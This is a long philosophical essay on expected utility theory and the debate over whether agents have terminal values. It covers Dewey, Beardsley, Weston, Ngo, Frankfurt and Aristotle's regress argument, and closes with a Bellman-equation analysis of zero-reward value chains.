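# Expected utility theory without terminal values

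## What does expected utility theory say, and where do terminal values enter it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when the results of a choice are uncertain. Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Each possible result of an act has a utility, which is a score for how much the agent prefers it. The act's expected utility is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability of that result given the act. Philosophers mostly treat the rule as a standard for how people ought to decide. Economists have also used it to describe and predict what people do, with mixed success.

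Textbooks usually explain expected utility theory in terms of means and ends. A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it apart from anything it leads to, and instrumental value if the agent values it for what they expect it to lead to. On this account, terminal value belongs to results, and acts are worth doing because of the results they may bring. Some philosophers reject this account because they think people value everything for what it leads to or supports. Some decision theorists object instead to scoring results at all once a "result" is defined as a complete description of how everything is, which philosophers call a world. How much of the theory remains if either objection is right depends on what the theory includes.

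### A walk in uncertain weather

Someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses this case to introduce the theory's three ingredients. Acts are the things the walker can do (take the umbrella, leave it). States are the things outside the walker's control that affect how the act turns out (it rains, it doesn't). Outcomes are the results, and the description of an outcome has to settle everything the agent cares about. Here there are three: the walker ends up dry but encumbered, or wet, or dry with free hands. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and the outcomes have these utilities:

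| | rain (0.6) | no rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The general formula is

$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ on the supposition that the agent does $A$. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "on the supposition" when an act is evidence for a state it can't influence. Umbrellas and weather raise no such trouble.) Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

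If the walker's ranking of the three outcomes stays the same but the numbers change to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, then taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it is now the better choice, so the theory needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The encumbered walk was halfway up the scale from "wet" to "free" with the first numbers, but is only a third of the way up with the second. With a 0.4 chance of a dry day, taking the umbrella is better exactly when that fraction is above 0.4.

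### Where the numbers come from

Most decision theorists now take utility in this sense to measure preference, whatever the preference is for, rather than money or pleasure. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper could not, so the same sums must be worth different amounts to them. Bentham and Mill later identified utility with pleasure or happiness. On the preference view, a parent who would rather die than let their child die has a utility function like anyone else.

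One can use gambles to turn preferences into numbers, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We adjust the chances in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

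The traveller's preferences fit both scales equally well. Every number on the second is four times the number on the first, plus one ($u' = 4u + 1$), so both scales rank all gambles in the same order. Preferences therefore determine utility only up to a choice of scale and zero point, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. An outcome with utility zero needn't be worthless to the agent, and a 10 on one person's scale isn't comparable to a 5 on somebody else's.

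The holiday procedure assumes that the traveller already values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do without that assumption. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B (continuity). The fourth condition is independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and that this function is unique up to scale and zero point.

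The independence axiom is the rule that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the agent prefers. In symbols, if $A \preceq B$ (B is at least as good as A), then for any $C$ and any probability $p$,

$$\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}.$$

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok gets the trip they choose. On heads they do, and on tails they go to Amsterdam whatever they chose. They should still choose Cardiff, because their choice only matters on heads, when it gets them the trip they like better.

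In the 1950s Maurice Allais found cases where many people violate the axiom, plausible as it sounds, and don't seem foolish for it. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the sure money. Next, change both options so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Many of the same people now prefer the option with the 2,500 dollar prize. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires that $0.34\,u(2400)$ be greater than $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$, and the second requires that it be smaller. One could defend these people by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars is a worse outcome than just getting nothing. This keeps the axiom but requires putting more into the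 description of an outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities in a lottery are given, but in most real decisions they aren't. To deal with this, the statistician Leonard Savage started from states and consequences (his word for outcomes) in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972). He defined a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person" and an act as an assignment of a consequence to every state. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, including a close relative of independence called the sure-thing principle, then the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. Those preferences determine a unique probability function over states, as well as a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. Roughly, an agent thinks rain is more likely than snow if they would rather have a given prize depend on rain.

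Both theorems are representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. It is a separate and contested question whether anything in the agent's head corresponds to the utility function, because other descriptions, with odder beliefs and a different rule of choice, fit the same preferences.

### Where terminal values come in

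On the usual account, terminal values enter expected utility theory through the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines outcomes as "objects of non-instrumental preferences" and acts as objects of instrumental preferences. A walker, for example, doesn't want to carry an umbrella for its own sake, and carrying it gets whatever value it has from the outcomes it makes likely.

The theorems are less demanding than this definition, because neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof nor Savage's has a premise about why the agent prefers one outcome to another. The prizes in a von Neumann-Morgenstern lottery can be a new car or a million dollars, and hardly anyone wants a million dollars for its own sake. Savage's running example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One of the consequences is a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, which it would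 be strange to call an ultimate end.

There is a pressure towards ends all the same, and it's clearest in Savage's theory, where an outcome must be worth the same in whatever state it occurs. Suppose someone can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, and doesn't know whether their friends are going to the beach or to the courts. "I have a bathing suit" can't serve as an outcome here, since its worth depends on where the friends go. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can. Anything whose worth hangs on an open question has to be split up until no open question matters, and means are just the sort of thing whose worth hangs on open questions. Carry on splitting for long enough and the outcomes turn into complete worlds. (Savage also needs an act that delivers each outcome in every state, including one that brings a bathing suit to the beach when everybody has gone to play tennis. The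 theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids this by giving probabilities and values to the same things, with no separate class of outcomes.)

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sharply distinguishes the two kinds of value by describing a decision system as a programmer might, giving each part a type so that mixing up two types is an error. The system has a list of outcomes (sister lives, sister dies) and a list of actions (give her penicillin, don't). A utility function takes an outcome and returns a utility, 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A probability function takes an action and returns a probability for each outcome, with survival at 0.9 given penicillin and 0.3 without. The system then computes the expected utility of each action, 0.9 and 0.3, and picks the action with the larger one. Utilities and expected utilities are both numbers, but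 they are different types because utilities attach to outcomes and expected utilities attach to actions.

Yudkowsky used the distinction between the expected utility of actions and the utility of outcomes to argue against the claim that everyone is secretly selfish. In his example, a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and a cynic answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. That is true of the expected utility of her action, but the argument was about which outcomes have utility for her, so the cynic has made a type error.

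In this system, actions lead directly to outcomes, so penicillin has no utility, and neither does anything else that lies between an action and its outcome. As Yudkowsky pointed out, instrumental values have disappeared. They return only when one adds the network of causes in between. If some state B tends to lead to C however one brings B about, a planner who wants C can aim at B first and then work out how to get B. Instrumental value in this sense is a shortcut in calculation, and the planner should drop it wherever it fails. For example, someone who needs to get into their car to buy chocolate won't tear the door off with a steam shovel. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that instrumental value also can't be added up, because that would be double counting. If the car keys, the drive and the shop all have value because of the chocolate, then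 adding their values to the chocolate's counts the same chocolate four times.

So in Yudkowsky's version, terminal values are basic, and instrumental values only track how well things serve them. A person who denies that there are terminal values has to explain what instrumental values track instead.

Expected utility theory assigns utilities to whole outcomes. "My sister recovers, and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with a single utility, and the sister's life is at most one of the things that determine it. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes on *Utility* explain more clearly how the parts relate to the whole. Suppose an agent ultimately cares about two things, being free of pain and being rich. The utilities of the four possible combinations don't depend on what the agent believes. But the utility of being free of pain, taken alone, is higher the more confident the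 agent is that they are rich if free of pain. It depends on the agent's beliefs even though freedom from pain is a basic desire, something they want for no further purpose.

Therefore, a thing is not necessarily a mere means just because its utility is an average that shifts with belief. Schwarz notes a similar case. If an agent cares about A and about B, the utility of "A or B" is derived from the utilities of A and B, but "A or B" is not a means of getting A. Expected utility theory averages over the ways a thing might turn out, and only some of these are things it leads to.

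### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say they reject "final outcomes" or "ultimate ends" may mean any of the following.

- There is no utility function over worlds, that is, no rule that gives each complete world a number from which the value of everything else follows as an average.
- Agents value nothing for its own sake. Whatever they value, they value for what it leads to or supports.
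- Reason can only select means. It has no standing to criticise ends.

An agent can have terminal values without having a utility function over worlds. Someone with a headache may want relief for its own sake and have no attitude toward complete histories of the universe, let alone a utility for each one.

Suppose an agent values each thing in their life only for its contribution to other things, yet their preferences among lotteries over complete histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The theorem then supplies a utility for every history. That utility belongs to the history as a whole, so it doesn't follow that the agent values anything in the history for its own sake. The theorem also doesn't show that the utility is the source of the agent's preferences rather than a summary of them. These points won't persuade someone who counts every preference between whole histories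 as a terminal value, on the grounds that a complete history leads to nothing beyond itself. They will think that denying terminal value rules out more than those who deny it suppose.

Philosophers usually call the claim about reason instrumentalism and trace it to David Hume, who wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* describes the Humean view as the view that practical reason is just theoretical reason in the service of desire, for instance in working out means to ends. Expected utility theory fits this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) introduces it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and its axioms alone restrict very little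 what an agent may care about. Schwarz says that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate the rule of maximising expected utility, since one can always imagine an agent with a basic desire to behave in just that way.

Hume's instrumentalism normally assumes that people have ends, which their desires supply, and limits only what reason can do about them. Hume's critics also assume that people have ends. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless there were also principles directing us to adopt certain ends. Gal Yehezkel argues that reason can approve or reject final ends, and can even set them independently of desire. The two sides disagree about whether reason can govern final ends, so a person who thinks there are none has no stake in the dispute as it stands. Such a person could even agree with the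 critics that reason can evaluate any desire. If every desire is justified only by what it supports, we can ask what any desire supports and fault it if it supports nothing.

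## Is anything wanted only for its own sake?

Most people who want chocolate, relief from a headache or another listen to a song couldn't say what they want it for. Anyone who claims that people value nothing for its own sake has to explain such cases away. The philosophers who come closest to this claim knew about these cases, but they were mostly attacking the idea of an end that is fixed, self-sufficient and beyond criticism. So it matters how much each of their arguments would prove.

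An argument against terminal values might show that people can revise their ends, that every end also has effects which a sensible person considers in deciding how much to want it, or that people value every end only for its effects. Only the third conclusion denies terminal value. Someone who loves playing the piano can admit that they may stop loving it one day, and that it has brought them most of their friends, and still play it for its own sake. Even if people want nothing only for its own sake, they may still want many things partly for their own sake.

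### Dewey's endless ends

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought moral philosophers had inherited a mistaken view of ends from Aristotle. On that view, an acorn grows because the full-grown oak is its end, and human conduct has ends in the same sense. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey (1922) complained that natural scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century while moral theorists kept them. His own account starts from activity. People throw things by instinct, see what happens and like some of the results. Then they take aim, and eventually they make targets, because throwing at a target is more interesting than throwing at random.

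Ends in this sense are turning points. A sailor makes for a harbour, but reaching it begins the next activity as much as it finishes the voyage. Dewey called ends "literally endless" because new activities keep having new consequences, which suggest new things to aim at.

Everything anyone has ever reached was probably also useful for reaching something else. But the denial of terminal value is a claim about why people want things, and a person can want something for its own sake even when it is also useful. For example, a sailor who has wanted to see Lisbon since childhood can also take on water there.

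Dewey also claimed that "an end-in-view is a means in present action", which sounds much closer to the denial. An end-in-view is a consequence that someone foresees and aims at, and Dewey (1964) explained that the means is the idea of that consequence. A man building a house works from his idea of it, so the idea is a means of getting the house. This is plausible, but the question about terminal value was about the house. The same idea would guide the man's work whether he wanted to live in the house, sell it, or simply have built a house.

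Much of Dewey's chapter is about what goes wrong when people consider only one end. A lie that would save a man's soul would still have the usual effects of lies on good faith. Ignoring those effects because the soul matters so much is like holding a finger close to your eye and deciding that it's larger than the mountain behind it. Dewey thought statesmen and captains of industry did this constantly, and everyone else did it whenever they wanted one thing badly enough. He wanted people to survey all the consequences, since only results can justify or condemn a means. This is a good argument against fanatics, but it assumes that people care about some of the results, and it leaves open whether they care about all of those for the sake of further results.

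### What was wrong with burning the house

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey borrowed a story from Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*. People in the story have always eaten their meat raw. Then a building burns down with pigs inside, and someone touches a burnt pig, licks his scorched fingers and discovers roast pork. In Dewey's retelling, the owners like it so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs in them and burning them down. Dewey argued that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, this would not be absurd, since they wanted roast pork and got it. The absurdity appears only when one considers what they destroyed to get the pork and how else they might have cooked it.

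The story is a good objection to the view that having an end settles what to do. Expected utility theory doesn't imply that view, because an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, houses included. Suppose a villager values a plate of roast pork at 3 and a house at 50, and the values add. Burning down the house for dinner leaves him 47 worse off. Roasting the pig over a small fire, with firewood he values at 1, leaves him 2 better off. In both cases, he values the pork at 3 for its own sake. The people in the story also liked the taste before they had any idea what else it might be good for, so roast pork is an odd example for someone who wants to get rid of terminal value.

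Dewey also made the subtler point that deliberation can change how much one values the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, the walker has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Getting to the lake no longer looks so attractive. One could still insist that the lake is worth as much as before and that the risks outweigh it.

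That answer is harder to give in the encyclopedia's other example, a man who has always bought cheap, durable suits and now needs one for job interviews. He can't tell from his old priorities how much style should count this time. If he gets the job, he'll be richer and may care more about style than he does now, or his tastes may change in ways he can't foresee. Dewey thought the man has to work out the weights as he chooses, and that he may leave the shop valuing style more than when he came in. So even fairly basic preferences are open to revision, which anyone who treats them as fixed inputs to the calculation will miss. But coming to value style more doesn't mean that he values it only for its effects.

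Dewey distinguished prizing from appraising. To prize something is to like it or hold it dear, which for Dewey largely meant tending to pursue it. To appraise it is to ask whether one ought to prize it, and the answer is a prediction that an act will have certain consequences and that you will value them. Critics objected that such predictions are empty unless something already has value. Dewey agreed that judgment eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that one can appraise that prizing too, on another occasion.

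So Dewey offers little support to someone who denies terminal value. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), he even said that arithmetic, like poetry, ought at some time and place to be "a good to be appreciated on its own account". He thought that pupils who never enjoy a subject for itself will be worse at using it for anything else. He did reject a permanent division of things into ends and means. On his view, whether a quality is an end or a means for someone depends on how they regard it at the time, so it can still be an end one day even if it is a means the next.

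### Could we ever have evidence of intrinsic value?

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley raised a different objection in "Intrinsic Value" (1965). He doubted that we could ever know that anything is good in itself, and if we can't, the notion doesn't help us decide what to do. "Pleasure and intrinsic goodness" (Conee 1980) reconstructs the argument Beardsley was resisting. The argument is that we know some things are good as means, and we couldn't know this unless we knew that some things are good in themselves, so we do know that some things are good in themselves.

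Beardsley rejected the premise that knowing what is useful depends on knowing what is intrinsically good, and offered good health as a counterexample. We have seen in a variety of situations that good health doesn't interfere with what people are trying to do, and that poor health gives them difficult problems and makes them less able to solve them. We can learn this without settling what, if anything, is good in itself.

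Conee replied that something can be useful in two senses, as an effective means of getting what people seek or as a means to something good. Beardsley's observations show that health is generally useful in the first sense. They don't show that it leads to anything good unless it's good to be free to pursue one's aims, and Beardsley hadn't explained how we could know that this freedom is good without evidence about what is good in itself. To illustrate the difference, Conee noted that consulting an authority on painless suicide may usually get people something they seek, in circumstances where nothing intrinsically good happens.

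Conee seems right about this, but Beardsley still has a reasonable point. A doctor can know what helps patients do what they want to do, and be very useful to them, without a theory of ultimate good. Similarly, an agent can learn which means are effective before it has settled its ends.

But both philosophers were asking what is good, or what we can know to be good, while the denial of terminal value is about what agents value. Someone can want chocolate for its own sake without any reason to think that eating it is intrinsically good, and could go on wanting it after Beardsley had convinced them that nobody will ever have such a reason. So even if his argument succeeds, it bears only on whether people can justify their terminal values, not on whether they have them.

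### Values that hold each other up

The environmental philosopher Anthony Weston was also concerned with justification. Philosophers in his field were trying to establish that forests and rivers have intrinsic value. In "Beyond Intrinsic Value" (1985), Weston argued that they had made this needlessly hard by expecting intrinsic values to be self-sufficient and abstract and to need a special kind of justification. He proposed instead that values depend on one another, and that we defend or criticise a value by showing how it connects with others.

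Ask a keen hiker why hiking matters, for example, and they may mention their health, the company of friends and the look of a valley in the early morning. Ask why the friends matter and the answer may well mention the hikes. On Weston's picture no item in this web has to sit at the bottom. (Whether support that runs in a circle can support anything is part of the old problem of whether a chain of means must end somewhere.)

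This convincingly describes how people defend what they value, but it's less clear that it describes how they value it. A hiker whose partner complains about the lost weekends may bring up the health benefits but intend to go whatever the doctors say. And even if hiking and friendship each make the other better, the hiker might still value either one without the other.

Some connections in the web are also between a part and a whole rather than a cause and an effect. Better health is an effect of hiking, but the look of the valley is part of the hike. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* calls the value that an experience adds to a whole "contributory" and distinguishes it from the value of a means. Hearing music may be good in itself and also contribute to a good evening. So one can accept Weston's claim that values are always connected to other values without accepting that they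 are all instrumental. His argument mainly supports the claim that every value can be criticized in light of other values, which is close to Dewey's view that people can revise their ends.

### Genes that only look terminal

Richard Ngo, who works on artificial intelligence, has suggested another reason to doubt the distinction. The goals we call terminal may just be old, and hard to replace because so much else depends on them.

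His analogy is with genes. We could sort an organism's genes into instrumental ones, which help it reproduce, and terminal ones, which it passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change, and neither do the genes animals need to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around their cells. If we call these genes terminal, we can correctly predict that other genes will evolve in whatever ways help to pass them on, even though no genes are terminal. The chlorophyll genes came early and later genes evolved to work with them, so it is now very difficult to find a replacement that doesn't break everything that depends on them.

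Ngo thinks human values develop in the same way. We start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies harden into goals, which lead to further strategies. We can then say which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, and on Ngo's view there's nothing more to say about which are terminal. He admits this doesn't tell people what to do when their goals conflict. He informally suggests that goals can often gain by trading with each other, and that people should look for compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

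Ngo's conclusion that there are no terminal genes depends on crediting the evolution of a whole species with an aim. If anything in evolution should be credited with an aim, a single gene is a better candidate. Some genes do spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, which biologists call gene drive. If we think of each gene as aiming at more copies of itself, then every gene is terminal relative to that aim.

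A more damaging reply doesn't depend on genes. Someone who eats spinach because they think it's healthy will lose interest on learning that it isn't, unless they also like it. Someone who wants chocolate doesn't need such a belief. They may well believe that chocolate is bad for them, which gives them a reason not to eat it, but they still want it. So the two wants differ in a way that has nothing to do with which came first. The difference matters in practice, because a want based on a false belief is mistaken in a way that a plain liking can't be.

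Someone who denies terminal value could answer that people want chocolate for the pleasure of eating it. But then pleasure replaces chocolate as the example. People seem able to want pleasure without any belief about its effects, just as they can want a headache to go away without any belief about the effects of its going away.

Ngo's account of how goals develop also fits some lives better than others. Many people do a job for forty years entirely for the money and never come to love it, while others try something once, for no particular reason, and love it straight away. Ngo needn't claim that every strategy becomes a goal, and perhaps someone who loves climbing from the first day already liked heights and hard exercise. Those likings would help explain the new love of climbing, but they wouldn't show that the person climbs in order to satisfy them.

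Even where strategies do harden, it's not obvious that this counts against terminal value. Someone who started eating spinach for their health might grow so fond of it that they'd keep eating it even if they stopped believing it was good for them. By that test, they now want spinach for its own sake, and Ngo has described how people acquire at least some of their terminal values. What causes a want can also differ from what the person wants. People probably like sugar because their ancestors needed the calories, but somebody eating cake isn't usually after calories.

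Another of Ngo's critics compared a mind to a company. The founders stand for the mind's original goals, and the employees for goals it adopts as means. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of management. Most employees who stop being useful are fired, but some stay, and occasionally the staff override the founders. If the founders could press a button that kept the company working for its original purposes forever, without any drawback, it seems they should. In that case, a mind would stop its means from becoming ends if it could, and the distinction between the two is real enough that turning one into the other is a mistake. Ngo's premise is that there is no such button, because one can't create a goal without giving it some influence, just as one can't hire people without letting them affect the company's culture. This may be true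 of human minds. It gives a reason to expect people's ends to change, and to accept that, but not to think that they have none.

### Managed and unmanaged goals

A 2026 proposal, written in reply to Ngo, keeps the idea of goals that take on other goals but replaces "instrumental" and "terminal" with "managed" and "unmanaged". Suppose a person wants caffeine and decides on coffee, and part of their mind starts trying to get it. If the coffee machine is broken, tea would now do just as well, and it would be a nuisance if that part kept fighting for a walk to the café or sabotaged the making of tea. According to the proposal, minds therefore manage such parts. A managed goal works within a limited domain and can't consider certain options, and its manager can change it or shut it down without its agreement. An unmanaged goal has no such manager.

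Management comes in degrees, though under the proposal most goals would probably fall near one end or the other. Closely managed parts seem weaker in many ways, because the restrictions that stop a few unwanted thoughts also block many useful ones. The suggested remedy is to rely on trust and pick parts that are honest and cooperative anyway, so they need little control.

This helps with one point that Ngo's critics raised, because it explains why a subgoal like getting coffee usually disappears without resistance when the reason for it does, and why some subgoals don't. But control over a goal and the reason for having it can vary separately. A parent may limit their poker to one evening a month and a fixed stake, and still love it for its own sake. Conversely, someone may sincerely believe that they want money only for what it will buy, even though the purposes it was meant to serve no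 longer control their pursuit of it. And if some goals are at the root, with nothing above them, a person who believes in terminal values will ask how those goals differ from terminal values. The proposal changes the vocabulary and adds some psychology, but it doesn't show that a goal at the root is there for the sake of its effects.

### Why it's useful to have final ends

In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), Harry Frankfurt agreed with Dewey that philosophers had separated means and ends too sharply. But his argument is a problem for anyone who wants to deny terminal value on the grounds that ends are useful.

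Frankfurt observed that a person with no final ends would have nothing worthwhile to do. They would be bored, and he took this boredom to be a serious threat to a person, not just an unpleasant mood. Final ends are therefore useful, because people need purposeful activity and can have it only if they care about something for its own sake. For the same reason, whether an end is worth adopting depends on the life one would lead in pursuing it as well as on how good it would be to achieve. An end that takes decades of absorbing work may be better to have than one that could be achieved in a few days. The means also become valuable in themselves, because working for something one cares about is part of what makes a life worth living.

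A card game on a long train journey shows how the two kinds of value are related. The players want to win, though they know winning will get them nothing. The journey goes faster if they try to win, and nobody can really try without, for the moment, wanting to. So *wanting to win* is useful to them even though winning isn't, and during the game they want the win for its own sake. If one of them played only as hard as was needed to pass the time, the game would probably get dull and the time would pass slowly.

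Even if every end has effects, it doesn't follow that people value every end only for its effects. Each thing a person cares about might have a good effect that made it wise to start caring about it, and the person might still care about it for its own sake. In Frankfurt's cases, the good effect depends on the person caring about the thing for its own sake.

Frankfurt claims that a life without final ends would be empty, but it doesn't follow that everybody must have them. His claim is partly about human psychology, and someone could reply that people are often absorbed in work they do for the sake of something else. It is also awkward to tell someone who has no final ends that having them is useful because it prevents boredom, since that is a reason for them only if they mind being bored.

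### The offer of a substitute

If someone values a thing only for its effects, they should be willing to exchange it for anything else that has the same effects. Someone who eats spinach only for its vitamins would accept a pill instead. But hardly any mother would exchange her child for a different one who was just as affectionate and just as likely to look after her in old age, even if she were promised that the exchange would leave nobody worse off and that she wouldn't remember it.

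Ngo's analogy suggests that attachments are like the chlorophyll genes, in that too much depends on them for a swap to be safe. That may well be why people are so wary of such offers in real life. But the mother in the example has a promise that nothing else will break. If she believes it and refuses anyway, fear of side effects can't be her reason. Her refusal may be stubborn, a product of evolution, or even a mistake, but it shows that she values this child for more than what the child leads to.

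The arguments from Dewey to Ngo give no reason to think that cases like this are illusions. They do make it very likely that people can revise any of their ends, and that every end has effects worth counting. Some agent unlike us could still have no terminal values, and it would take the pill, the substitute child and every other fair exchange. It would want each thing only for the sake of something else, and many philosophers since Aristotle have thought that no agent can want everything that way.

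## Must a chain of means end in something wanted for itself?

The best-known argument that people must want some things for their own sake comes from Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*. A Greek army wanted bridles so that its cavalry could ride, and it wanted cavalry so that it could win. Aristotle used this example to show how one aim can serve another, and he thought that such a chain has to stop somewhere. If we wanted each thing only as a means to another, he argued, there would be no end to it, and our desire would be "empty and vain". Spelled out, the argument runs:

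1. People desire some things.
2. Whatever a person desires, they desire either for its own sake or for the sake of something else that they desire.
3. If a person desired everything for the sake of something else, the chain of things they desire would go on for ever.
4. If the chain went on for ever, their desire would be empty and vain.
5. People's desire is not empty and vain.
6. Therefore people desire at least one thing for its own sake.

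The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who denies terminal value has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is wrong as stated, because the things a person desires could form a circle. To repair the argument, one has to add that circular desire would be just as empty.

The argument also depends on what "empty and vain" means. In his notes on Aristotle, the translator C. D. C. Reeve explains that the Greek word for "empty" suggests a cup that nobody can fill, while the word for "vain" suggests foolishness. An endless chain of means may well make desire impossible to satisfy permanently. Dewey's sailor, who begins a new voyage from every harbour, is never permanently satisfied, but he isn't foolish to sail. The argument needs the stronger claim that he would have no reason to sail at all.

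### Endless chains and loops

A chain of means can stop, as when an army wants bridles for the sake of victory and victory for its own sake. It can go on forever, with victory wanted for safety, safety for trade, and so on. Or it can loop, if the army wants victory for the tribute that pays for more bridles.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, philosophers face the same options when they ask what justifies a belief or what a thing's existence depends on. In ethics, hardly anyone has explicitly defended endless chains or loops, so the best defences of them come from other fields.

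The encyclopedia uses borrowed sugar to explain what seems wrong with an endless chain. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag, yet no one else has one fewer. If each thing in the chain gets its value from the next, that value also seems to come from nowhere.

Ricki Bliss, who writes about what things depend on for their existence, has a good reply. Everyone in the chain can say where they got their sugar. The chain doesn't explain why it contains any sugar, but perhaps it was never meant to. Graham Priest makes a similar point with an endless row of objects, each becoming active only if the next one activates it. Either all of them are active or none are. Both are consistent, and nothing in the row determines which is the case.

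Someone who wants each thing for the sake of another, in an endless chain, can always answer the question "What do you want that for?", and their wants are consistent. But wanting nothing in the chain would be equally consistent, so the chain gives them no reason to want all of it rather than none.

Peter Klein tries to avoid even this gap for beliefs. He thinks every justified belief needs an endless supply of further reasons, but he denies that a reason passes its own justification down the chain. One claim may be a reason for another simply because it makes the other more probable. Since no justification is passed down, Klein doesn't have to explain where it first came from.

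This defence doesn't carry over to value. A bridle is an effective means of riding whether or not anyone wants to ride, so its effectiveness doesn't depend on what comes later in the chain. But someone who learns that riding is worthless to them loses their reason to want a bridle. Conee drew much the same distinction in his reply to Beardsley.

The best defence of loops comes from Laurence BonJour's account of justified belief. On his view, a system of beliefs is justified by how well its beliefs fit together, and a single belief is justified only by belonging to such a system. One could treat Weston's web of values in the same way. Hiking, health and friendship might together make up a good life, and each might owe its value to its place in that life. This attractive view avoids the objection that each value is justified only by another value that needs justifying in turn. But a person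 who holds it seems to want the life as a whole for its own sake, so the whole has terminal value for them even if its parts do not.

### What happens when every reward is zero

One can state the regress argument exactly by putting numbers on the chain. The usual tool is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It applies to an agent that moves from one state to another by choosing actions. A reward is a number that the agent gets for a single step, apart from what follows. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces whatever comes one step later. The value of a state is then the best available sum of reward and discounted expected value of the next state:

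$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R$ is the place for terminal value, and $\gamma V(s')$ is the place for instrumental value. If nothing has terminal value, every reward is zero and the equation becomes

$$V(s)=\gamma\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

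Textbooks often define the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from it. On that definition, if an agent has no rewards, every state has a value of zero. It's fairer to someone who denies terminal value to ask whether *any* numbers satisfy the equation, since each means in a chain might then get its value from the next.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that the world has finitely many states, and that the state value furthest from zero is 10. By the equation, that value is 0.9 times an average of values no further from zero than 10, so it is at most 9, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every number except zero. It also works for infinitely many states if their values are bounded. If $B$ is the smallest bound on their distance from zero, then $B\le\gamma B$, and so $B=0$.

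Without the bound, the states in an endless chain can have positive value even though no step ever brings a reward. For example, the first state could be worth 10, the next 11.1, the next 12.3, and so on, so that each is worth 0.9 times the one after it. Each value is consistent with the next, though the hundredth step leads to a state worth more than 370,000. A parallel chain could start at 20 and grow at the same rate, and an agent that held these values would prefer it. Financial bubbles are similar, in that people pay for an asset that will never earn anything because they expect to sell it for more. An agent can therefore prefer one endless chain to another, provided that it expects ever more from them. But the values of the two chains could be swapped without breaking any rule, which would reverse the agent's preference.

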